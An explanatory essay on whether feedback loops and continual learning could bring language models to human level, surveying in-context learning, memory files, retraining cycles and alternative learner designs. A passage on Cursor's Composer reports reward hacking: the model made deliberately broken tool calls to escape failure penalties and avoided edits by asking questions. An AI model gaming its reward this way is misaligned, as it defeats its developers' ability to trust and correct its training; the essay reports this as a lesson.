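# Could feedback loops bring current AI systems to human level, and is human level a useful milestone?

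## What a feedback loop is, and which ones language models already have

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquire their abilities while the developer trains them. The learning stops when training ends, and the model stays the same until the developer releases a new version. A new employee, by contrast, arrives with general abilities and learns much of what the job requires over the following months, largely from mistakes and corrections.

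According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, many researchers regard this difference as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. Some expect existing models to reach human level if developers add feedback loops, in which the results of a model's actions return to it and change what it does next. Others think reaching human level will take a different kind of learner. Still others object to the goal itself, because "human level" may be too vague to serve as a milestone. Language models already run inside more feedback loops than "the learning stops" suggests.

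### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights store grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. Developers then add shorter rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

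Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. If a user tells it in a chat that it did a good job, the weights don't change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, states that "when users are talking to the model, it isn't learning".

Freezing a model's weights has advantages. Transformer points out that if every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could easily push a model towards racist output, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erase part of its original training. A frozen model is also easier to test. A government safety institute checking for dangerous capabilities examines the same model that the public will use, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that the result stays valid until the next update.

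Information can also reach a model through its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own output. Windows have grown large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates to some 25 novels. Models can learn from this material, an ability called in-context learning that OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. For example, a model shown a few entries in an unfamiliar filing system will usually file the next one correctly. In-context learning does not change the model's weights, and the contents of the window are lost when the session ends unless other software saves them.

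In symbols, a model computes

P(next token | context, weights)

that is, the probability of each possible next token, given what is in the window and what is in the weights. Training changes the weights. A conversation changes only the context.

Many products add a store outside the model, such as a folder of files or a database, from which software copies text that seems relevant into the context. The "memory" features of chatbots generally work this way. Claude can bring up something a user mentioned last month because the software around it kept a record and looked it up. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, compares the weights, external stores and the context window by how much effort it takes to write to them and how dependable they are afterwards. Writing to the weights takes the most effort, but the model then recalls the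 material most reliably. An external store is easy to write to and easy for people to inspect, though the system has to find the right entry every time it needs one. The context window is the fastest to use, but it keeps its contents for the shortest time.

### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer comes on at six and goes off at eight, however warm the house is. Engineers call this an open-loop system because the temperature of the house has no effect on the timer. As a result, the house overheats every mild day. Replacing the timer with a thermostat closes the loop. The boiler warms the room, a sensor measures the temperature, and the boiler stays on or shuts off depending on that measurement.

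A closed loop corrects only what its sensor measures. A thermostat directly above a radiator will switch the heating off while the rest of the house is still cold. Closing a loop also doesn't make a system learn. A thermostat responds to temperature, but after ten winters it still applies the same rule as on its first day. Much of the disagreement about language models is about this difference between responding to feedback and learning from it.

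### Four loops in one coding job

Suppose that on Monday a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The shop shows the wrong delivery date for orders at the end of February. A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and passes results back to it. The job is invented, but the mechanics come from three real products: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model.

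The fastest loop runs many times a second. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, so each token becomes part of the input for the next. This loop is limited because no outside information enters it. The model can build on reasoning it has written out, or even notice a mistake a few lines up, but if it has misunderstood how the shop stores dates, writing more text won't supply the missing fact.

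Tools supply the model with facts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the shop's tests. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command on the programmer's machine, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. For example, if a test fails, the model receives the error message and responds with an edit to the code. The harness applies the edit, and the tests run again. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message, which may take hundreds of rounds. The test serves as the thermometer here, and the loop is closed in the full engineering sense.

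It is still the thermostat kind of closed loop. The Codex harness sends the entire history with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin calls the requests stateless because the server does not need to keep the conversation between them. The prompt and output must fit in the window together, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the original. This step is called compaction, and the job continues from there.

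On Tuesday the programmer opens a new session to fix a related bug, and the context window is empty. Anthropic's engineers say the core difficulty for agents on long projects is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*). To address this, they had one agent set up the working environment and another make progress in steps, leaving material for the next session to pick up.

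Claude Code handles the everyday version with two kinds of file, according to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. People write the first kind, named CLAUDE.md, to give the model standing instructions for a project. Anthropic suggests adding a line when, for example, the model makes the same mistake a second time, so a person is the sensor in this loop. The model writes the second kind, called auto memory, as it works. If a programmer mentions on Monday that the tests need a local database running, a note about it can already be in the model's context when a new session starts on Tuesday.

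Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first, load at the start of a session, and the model has to open the more detailed files when it needs them. The notes are stored on one machine and last until the user or the model edits or deletes them. Anthropic also warns that the notes are context, which the model is not guaranteed to follow. A note about the database therefore influences the model the way any other text in the context window does, and the model's weights are the same on Tuesday as they were on Monday.

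Only the slowest of the loops changes the weights. Developers collect data from the use of one version and train the next on it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes an unusually quick example. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with it, converts the users' responses into reward signals and uses these to adjust the weights. Engineers then test whether the new version has become worse in some unexpected way, and release it if it has not. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small and the figures are Cursor's own, but the cycle can run several times a day.

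Cursor's training of Composer also shows what can happen when a feedback loop measures the wrong thing. At first Cursor threw out every training example in which the model had issued an invalid tool call. The model could therefore avoid the penalty for failing a task by making a broken call when it was likely to fail, and training made deliberate broken calls more common. The reward also depended partly on the edits the model made, so the model could avoid a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues report that the engineers changed how they computed the reward in both cases.

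| Loop | What feeds back | Where it is stored | How long it lasts | Who runs the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | The model's own latest token | Context window | Until compaction or the end of the session | The software that runs the model |
| Tool results within a task | Test results, error messages, file contents | Context window | Until compaction or the end of the session | The harness |
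| Notes between sessions | Corrections, preferences, facts about the project | Files outside the model, which the harness loads into the context | Until someone edits or deletes them | The model and the user write, the harness loads |
| Training the next version | Users' responses, in the form of rewards | Weights | Until later training overwrites it | The developer |

Language models already have feedback loops, so the question is which loops are missing and which are merely weak. If the programmer's remark about the database is saved as a note, it lasts, but the model has to be given it again every morning. If the remark becomes training data, it might affect the weights, but only as a tiny fraction of billions of tokens, at a time the developer chooses and in a version that serves every customer. The main candidate for the missing loop is one that lets a deployed system turn its own week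 on the job into lasting skill at that job, as an employee does. No row of the table describes such a system. Transformer reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose writing on the subject set off much of the recent argument, has called the lack of this loop a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks.

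### Continual learning

That ability is called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. The term covers a yes-or-no question and several questions of degree, and people who argue about whether AI systems have it are often answering different questions.

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes being a continual learner from being an effective one. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. It is an effective one to the extent that it updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently from the updates, and keeps its existing capabilities. The updates can be to the weights, the context, a memory store, the harness or the tools.

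A coding agent with a notes file passes the yes-or-no test, and the series counts such files as an early form of continual learning. Hou and colleagues use nearly the same test, in which a system has learned something only if it writes information back in a form that affects later behaviour. A system that samples twenty answers to a question and returns the best one has used extra computation, but the next user meets the same system as before.

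That test is easy to pass, so the argument is mostly about degree. Current agents look weakest on efficiency. Agents based on language models collectively accumulate research experience far faster than any single scientist, but *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* judges that nothing has yet made them as good at carrying a research project from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice. Many things besides poor learning could explain that shortfall, so it is at most suggestive, but it is consistent with agents improving little despite recording a great deal of experience.

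It also matters whether the agent or a person does the work. The second post of the series, which defines the term, compares an agent that fails a few times, succeeds and writes down what made the difference with an agent whose user reads the transcripts and writes the same note for it. The post rates the second arrangement as less effective because it uses human effort, which is slow and scarce. The frequent retraining of Composer is harder to classify. The same post lists it as an example of updating weights after deployment, but the title of a personal blog post, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, rejects the label for a similar scheme, in which a developer would add successful transcripts to the training of a new model every month. Composer passes the yes-or-no test but is still far from being a substitute for an employee who learns how one company works. Cursor says it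 is exploring versions for particular organisations.

The remaining matter of degree is what a system loses as it learns. Starting a new session with an empty window loses Monday's lessons but does no damage, because the model simply reverts to what it was. Training can do worse. In the textbook version of the problem, which Hou and colleagues set out, tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on arrive in order, each with its own data and its own measure of error, or loss. After task k the aim is to keep the sum

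L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ

low, where each L is the expected loss on one task. But the data for the earlier tasks are by then mostly out of reach, so the training process sees little besides Lₖ and pushes that down.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because the network uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so a change that reduces error on a new task can increase error on old ones.

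Researchers first saw the effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it is still a large part of why developers do not let deployed models update themselves freely. There are many methods for limiting it, with mixed results.

### Human-level AI and AGI

The other half of the question needs definitions too. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page that the research group has since revised, starts from AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do, and then distinguishes versions of the idea. Three are enough to begin with:

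- Human-level AI at any cost: AI that can reproduce what a human does, however expensive or slow it is to run.
- Human-level AI at human cost: AI that can replace a human, because it is as cheap and works in the same situations.
- High-level machine intelligence: the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The last wording comes from surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022. It excludes tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and the standard is whether machines could do the work, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is often a synonym for human-level AI, though some definitions require more and some less. Critics object to all of these terms.

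None of the three definitions mentions learning. They describe what a system can do, so on a literal reading a frozen model would qualify if its training had already covered every task. But humans can also learn an unfamiliar job over a few months. If "everything a human can do" includes that, a system without continual learning falls short by definition, however much it knows at release.

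## The case that adding loops to current models would be enough

New employees are often of little use for months, and then become hard to replace. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Language models, on his account, have plenty of ability on the first day but are no better at the job six months later.

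If Patel is right, the short route to human-level AI is to add the missing kind of learning and leave the rest of the system roughly as it is. That conclusion also assumes that developers can fit such learning into existing models, which Patel himself doubted in 2025.

### What Patel could not teach his models

Patel had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. He wanted models to rewrite machine-made transcripts to read well, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. Rewording the models' instructions produced nothing close to that improvement, so he kept paying a person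 to do the transcripts.

The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and told the model bluntly that its version was poor, its next suggestion was often good. The improvement was gone by the next session. Summaries of old sessions helped only partly. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won optimisation that it had developed with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

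Patel's best-known illustration is about learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, having never played before. Patel thinks no notes would ever be good enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagined an infinite line of students writing notes for each other, and he still expected every one to fail on her first try.

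The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing one depends on the lips, breath and fingers, which are hard to describe in text. Editing a transcript may be closer to following a style guide. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also points out that a developer has options the music teacher lacks. The developer can write notes that run to hundreds of thousands of words, build custom tools for the student, and send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as necessary. If a few paragraphs of Patel's own writing can correct a model, he could save them and load them at the start of every session. A comment in the code could explain why an optimisation is there, though Zvi did not know whether that would work yet.

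These are suggestions, not results, but Zvi's comparison with what it takes to train people is fair. A hundred hours is not much compared with the college degree, four years of medical school and residency, which loses money for the hospital, that an American doctor needs. But the hundred hours were Patel's own time, and his editors did most of their learning themselves.

How much this matters depends on how much of a job is specific to one workplace. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate them all within about five years. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that scenario. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) explains the difference with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said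 that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel agreed that it could be done, but objected that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist has a hundred other small judgements to make that day. He concluded that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each of those judgements.

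### Learning within the session

One remedy leaves the weights frozen and tries to make learning within a session good enough that nothing else is needed. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), describes this as the AI laboratories' main bet. They train models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks that software can check, in thousands of simulated settings. The laboratories hope this produces general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with those skills could then learn a particular job from its context window. If an employee needs six months to become productive, the developer must fit six months of experience into the window.

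This plan could work even if models learn inefficiently. Patel puts their sample efficiency in training at about a millionth of a human's, but training happens once, and the developer spreads its cost over billions of sessions. Someone using the model at work needs it to learn quickly within the session, and models have been getting better at that.

Amodei, of Anthropic, defended a version of this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He wasn't certain, but expected them to get most of the way there. A context window of a million tokens already holds what would take a person days or weeks to read.

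Amodei accepts that sample efficiency is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any human sees. His tentative explanation is that a brain starts with structure from evolution, while a network starts with random weights, so training does some of what evolution did as well as some of what learning does. On that view, the amount of data a model needed in training is weak evidence of how fast the trained model can pick up a job.

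Amodei's best evidence is from programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a coding agent reads it into the context window. Amodei told Patel that unfamiliarity with the code is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this concedes the main point, which is that the context window is enough when the relevant information is available.

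Both of them can be right. Learning within a session should help most in jobs whose knowledge is recorded or could be. A video editor's sense of an audience is a harder case, but Amodei thought a capable model could learn much of it by studying old interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and by asking the staff questions.

The laboratories pay for simulated settings in which models practise using Excel or a web browser. Patel also argued in December 2025 that this practice is pointless if models are about to learn on the job, since humans don't rehearse every program they might need. If models are not about to learn that way, Patel argued, then AGI is not imminent.

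Amodei answers that the practice is meant to give models breadth. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could continue a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, in effect fitting a rough line through the numbers. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks widens. Patel partly grants a simpler answer, that even an excellent learner would be cheaper to run if it learned Excel once, in training, instead of again for every customer. The spending on practice is therefore weak evidence about how well the models learn.

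Patel wrote in June 2026 that it is an open empirical question whether the skills carry over to running an election campaign or building a company. He took Amodei's remark that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained on short ones as a hint that the skills may not carry over, though he said he might be reading too much into it. Long contexts also need a lot of memory, which limits how far this remedy can be extended.

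### Moving experience into the weights

The other remedy is to let experience change the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a model as having two enormous memories with no path between them. It compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The essay grants that notes, search and long contexts might be enough for practical purposes, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. It argues that they might still fall short because in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could create new ones, though this is a conjecture about how models work.

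Patel also considers frozen weights a waste. By his figures, a laboratory uses 30 to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model. Yet only real use reveals what organisations need and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

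One workplace supplies very little data, and changing a model's weights usually requires a lot. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code, does learn from its users, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day and uses them all to learn one thing, which edits people accept. One editor's week of work produces far less data. This is why Patel sees continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems.

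The solution he discusses at most length is on-policy self-distillation, which uses what the model has learned in context to train its weights. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher. The same model without the session is the student. The student attempts a task from the job, and at each token the training compares two sets of probabilities:

teacher: P(next token | task, session, weights)

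student: P(next token | task, weights)

Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If it works, the student acts as though it remembered the session, with nothing extra in its context window. The method doesn't need a task with a checkable answer. It also corrects the student at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for an entire attempt.

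The student can only learn what the teacher picked up during the session, so the method depends on good in-context learning. The two remedies are therefore partly complementary, because better learning within a session would also improve what the method trains into the student's weights.

Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises in it. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plays dozens of simulated games internally for each step in the real game. After two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had spent the same time on it, though an office is much harder to simulate.

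Google Research published a method with both elements in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model periodically stops taking input, moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights, and then trains on examples it generated itself. At the time, the method was not part of a product.

### How large the gap is

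People at Anthropic have been the most publicly confident that the problem is tractable. Amodei, who had already called it easier than it looks, told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He described longer contexts, one of several ideas his company was pursuing, as an engineering problem rather than a research problem. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Transformer reports that his forecast and Amodei's earlier remark left some people wondering whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't. Both forecasts come from a company that sells the models, and it would be hard to check whether a solution is "satisfying". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special solution.

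In his 2025 essay, Patel imagined a model that turns a user's feedback into a set of practice problems and trains on them, but he doubted that this would be flexible enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment under the essay that people do something simpler. They notice that a piece of work went well or badly, either because a colleague says so or because they look at the result themselves, and the brain then makes something like a reinforcement-learning update. He thought an AI system could learn from the same two signals, though it would currently do so worse than a person for two reasons, both matters of degree.

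A model that trains on its own checks of its work needs those checks to stay accurate even as training rewards it for exploiting their errors. Cursor's engineers saw a related problem when Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a penalty. If a model gives itself credit for choosing clips that merely look lively, it will learn to choose more of them.

The other is sample efficiency. Suppose Patel tells a new editor that a clip starts too slowly. The editor works out why and cuts the next fifty clips differently. A reinforcement-learning system that receives only a low score for the clip may need many attempts to identify the opening as the problem.

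Greenblatt said that AI systems were improving at both, and he thought better continual learning might well come from building on in-context learning. But a difference of degree can still be very large. If Patel's figure of a millionth is even roughly right for training, a model whose weights were updated by today's methods would learn almost nothing from a job that offers twenty useful corrections a month. The argument does give a reason to expect gradual progress without a wholly new principle. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, whom Zvi quotes, expected progress to be more sudden. He thought a limitation of this sort holds until somebody finds a "magic trick", as happened when reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning turned out to work.

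### Copies that pool what they learn

What an editor learns stays with that editor, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a developer could in principle merge what all of them learn. Patel argued that a model working as an accountant in one place and a programmer in another would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought it might become a superintelligence fairly quickly, even without further improvements to the underlying algorithms. If so, AI would not stay at human level for long. The researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him a version in which specialised agents do different jobs and a central model periodically absorbs what they have learned.

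Greenblatt's comment on Patel's essay accepted the reasoning but added a condition about computing cost. His rough estimate is that a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. Dividing the two gives

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes.

If a model could learn as much from each experience as the most capable people do, and with as little computation, a single training run would provide thousands of lifetimes of learning. The model would be far beyond human ability almost immediately. But learning that much from each experience may take far more computation than a brain uses. If it took a thousand times more, the same run would provide about three lifetimes. The speed of the pooled route therefore depends on how much computation each lesson needs, which nobody knows yet.

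Patel has since added reasons to expect something slower. In December 2025 he predicted that returns would diminish, so that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing the others had missed. He also expected rival laboratories to copy any early success quickly. By August 2026 he thought that merging every customer's updates into the main model might be harder than updating one customer's weights.

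Even giving each customer separate weights can waste computation. Hardware runs a model efficiently when it handles many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. A person with a private set of weights might need over a hundred times as much computation for each answer, while a large company could send enough requests to run its own version efficiently.

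Pooling also helps least with the problem that started the argument, which is learning what is particular to each workplace. General skills, such as reading a balance sheet, are useful to every customer, but Patel's taste in clips and one laboratory's way of preparing slides are not. Patel himself says that a shared training run cannot hold everything particular to each company. A pooled model could become better than any human at the general part of many jobs and still need to learn the local part separately in each place.

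### Whether learning is the last missing piece

People who argue that loops would be enough often reason that because humans learn on the job and models do not, this must be what separates them. But they also have to show that no other important difference would remain. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts a shorter path to AGI only if no other major obstacle emerges.

Patel himself expects other obstacles. General understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once seemed to him to be what stood between AI and AGI. He wrote that if he had been shown Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. He predicts that after real progress on continual learning, he will again say that AI still needs "X, Y, and Z". This record is a good reason for caution, but it can't settle the matter. If human-level AI is possible, some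 obstacle has to be the last one, and beforehand it would look much like the earlier ones.

Learning is an especially strong candidate for the last missing ability, because a model that learns well can fill its other gaps. A model that is bad at spreadsheets but learns as people do will not stay bad at them. Patel argues similarly that because people learn to control existing robots remotely with very little practice, a system that learned like a person would solve much of robotics without better hardware.

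Whether adding learning would be enough depends on what "learning" means. If it means picking up any job as quickly and broadly as a person does, adding it would be enough almost by definition, because that ability already includes good judgement and an understanding of what went wrong. Greenblatt made the related point that people usually count the speed of learning on the job as part of intelligence. Developers are likely to release a much weaker version first. Patel compares it with in-context learning, which was impressive in GPT-3 and has needed years of improvement since. An agent with this partial version could still misread its failures and store the wrong lessons.

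In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt also guessed that something other than learning was the limit for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents working alone on software could not match a human who had three hours. People can learn little on the job in three hours, so a lack of learning can explain only a little of that failure. The agents were bad at carrying out long sequences of steps, or they got confused.

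The models of 2026 are more useful for programming than earlier ones. In February, Amodei told Patel that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, and he estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel answered with a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. They were working on code they already knew well, where an assistant without their experience would probably help least. The study used older models, and Amodei's figures come from his own company. But by June 2026 Patel was also writing that models could solve more ambitious problems over longer periods. The models improved without human-like learning on the job, which suggests that Greenblatt was right about what had been holding the agents back.

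Progress has been slower in work that involves operating a computer through its screen. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in a little over a year, but that unreliability was still one of the things blocking the models' use. Four months later Patel was still asking why computer use lagged behind coding, which he attributed partly to the difficulty of practising repeatedly on real websites. Greenblatt's point still holds for such jobs, because an agent that can't dependably operate the software has a more immediate problem than being unable to remember the previous week's work.

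Patel's podcast work needs neither long plans nor control of a screen, so it is a cleaner test of the diagnosis. In the February interview he gave models perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, up from the five he had given them for his text tasks in general the previous June. These are one user's rough ratings, but the models had evidently become more useful to him without learning his preferences. He was still hiring people. Greenblatt accepted that learning could well be the limit in this job, but he expected simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning to fix it. He thought Patel lacked a convenient product that ran the training for him.

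## The case that a different kind of learner is needed

Greenblatt's remedy for the podcast job, fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning, assumes that a language model is the right thing to train. Other researchers reject that assumption, though they agree with Patel that learning on the job is missing. They think a language model's design suits it to absorbing a fixed collection of data once, and that feeding results back to it won't make it keep learning for as long as it is in use. They propose different replacements, some of which conflict.

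### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. Animals learn as they act, so he finds a separate training phase odd. In 2025 he and his former student David Silver wrote an essay about a coming "era of experience", in which AI systems would learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites the essay for the worry that a system which never interacts with an environment cannot learn anything beyond what humans already know.

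Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed, another former student. They explain their reasoning in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Their reasoning rests on what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be continually updated.

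A small example shows why updating could matter so much. Suppose a learner can store only two numbers, the slope and height of a straight line, and has to predict y = x² for x between 0 and 10. The best single line for the whole range, by average squared error, is

y ≈ 10x − 16.7

and at the ends of the range it is wrong by 16.7. If the learner instead refits the line to whichever stretch of length 1 it is in, the error never exceeds about 0.17. Refitting needs no extra storage. It cuts the worst error a hundredfold because the learner spends its two numbers only on the part of the curve in front of it.

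But a learner that could store three numbers could store the curve itself and never need to refit. The hypothesis therefore matters only if the world stays too big for the learner, however large the learner becomes. That is plausible, since the world contains other people and machines as complicated as the agent. A language model is somewhere between the two learners in the example. In effect, it stores many lines and uses the context window to help pick one. Amodei is betting that broad training will store enough of them. Sutton and Javed would expect the stored lines to be inadequate as soon as a job requires something the training didn't cover.

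They call synthetic data, which models or simulators generate, "a big mistake" for the same reason. A simulator is smaller than the world, so an agent that trains in one learns the simulator's simplifications. This is no problem for chess or Go, where a simulator can contain every rule. Some office work is similar to Go, since a program's tests run the same way in a copy of the codebase as in the original, but a simulator can't reproduce an audience's tastes that exactly.

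Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. According to Sequoia Capital, Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The company is new and has yet to meet these aims, and its founders stand to gain if people accept that a different kind of learner is needed.

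### Observation, action and the switch between them

Dupoux and colleagues contrast AI systems with children. A toddler with a new toy may bang it about, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what it could do, and can switch between these without being told to. AI systems depend on engineers to collect the data, choose the training method, check the results and decide when to stop. The researchers argue that this dependence may explain some of the trouble AI systems have in real use, where cases keep arising that were absent from the training data. The mix of cases also keeps changing, so a bigger collection of old data cannot fully prepare a model for them.

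The paper divides learning into two systems. System A learns from observation. For example, six-month-old infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of this ability with monkey faces. This happens through looking, without rewards or instructions. Next-token prediction, the long first phase of a language model's training, is also System A learning. System A handles huge amounts of data well and finds abstract patterns in it. But it cannot choose which data it needs next, and its knowledge isn't directly connected to action. Observation alone also makes it hard to distinguish causation from correlation.

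System B learns from action. Children don't learn to walk by copying how adults do it. They roll, crawl, stand up, wobble and fall over. In the notation of reinforcement learning, System B looks for a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at step t. The number γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. System B can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated. However, someone or something has to supply r, and outside games it is rarely obvious what r should be. The learner also needs many attempts to find out which actions bring reward. A simulated human body can move in 200 to 300 independent ways, which gives far too many combinations to try blindly.

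Each system can make up for what the other lacks. System A can reduce a camera image to a few useful quantities and predict the effects of actions, so that System B can simulate an action before taking it. System A can also encourage exploration by rewarding System B for finding outcomes that System A failed to predict. System B can direct the eyes and hands to collect informative data for System A. MuZero and Dreamer, two programs that learn to play games, already combine the systems and play better than people, but engineers specified in advance how the two parts work together.

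System M is the controller that would replace the engineers. It would monitor simple signals, such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and use them to open and close connections between System A, System B and a store of past episodes. Sleep is the clearest natural example. The brain largely shuts off the senses and muscles while memory replays recent experience to both learning systems. A language model's developers do this job by hand. They run a long phase of System A, then a shorter phase of System B, and then stop the learning entirely. Researchers have built fragments of System M, such as programs that replay their most surprising experiences most often, but nobody has combined them. Dupoux and colleagues describe their own version as a conceptual sketch.

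They propose to build it by imitating evolution. A set of numbers, φ, would act as a genome, specifying a fixed System M and the starting state of Systems A and B. An agent would then live a simulated life in which A and B learn under M's control, and an outer process would score the whole life and adjust φ. Each lifetime gives the outer process only one data point, so it would need millions of lifetimes, in simulators that are realistic and run faster than real time. Sutton and Javed's hypothesis counts against this plan as much as against synthetic data. The paper describes fully autonomous learners as "probably decades away".

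The paper contains no experiment, so its value is in its diagnosis of the problem, and there may be a simpler solution than the one it proposes. According to the paper, people now do the work of System M by choosing data, running training and checking results. All of that happens on computers, so a language model with access to its own training pipeline might take over much of it without a new architecture. Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle already runs with little human input beyond testing and repairs to the reward. Dupoux and colleagues regard existing methods of adapting a model during use as minor variations on a rigid system, and I agree that they are minor compared with a child learning an entire language after birth.

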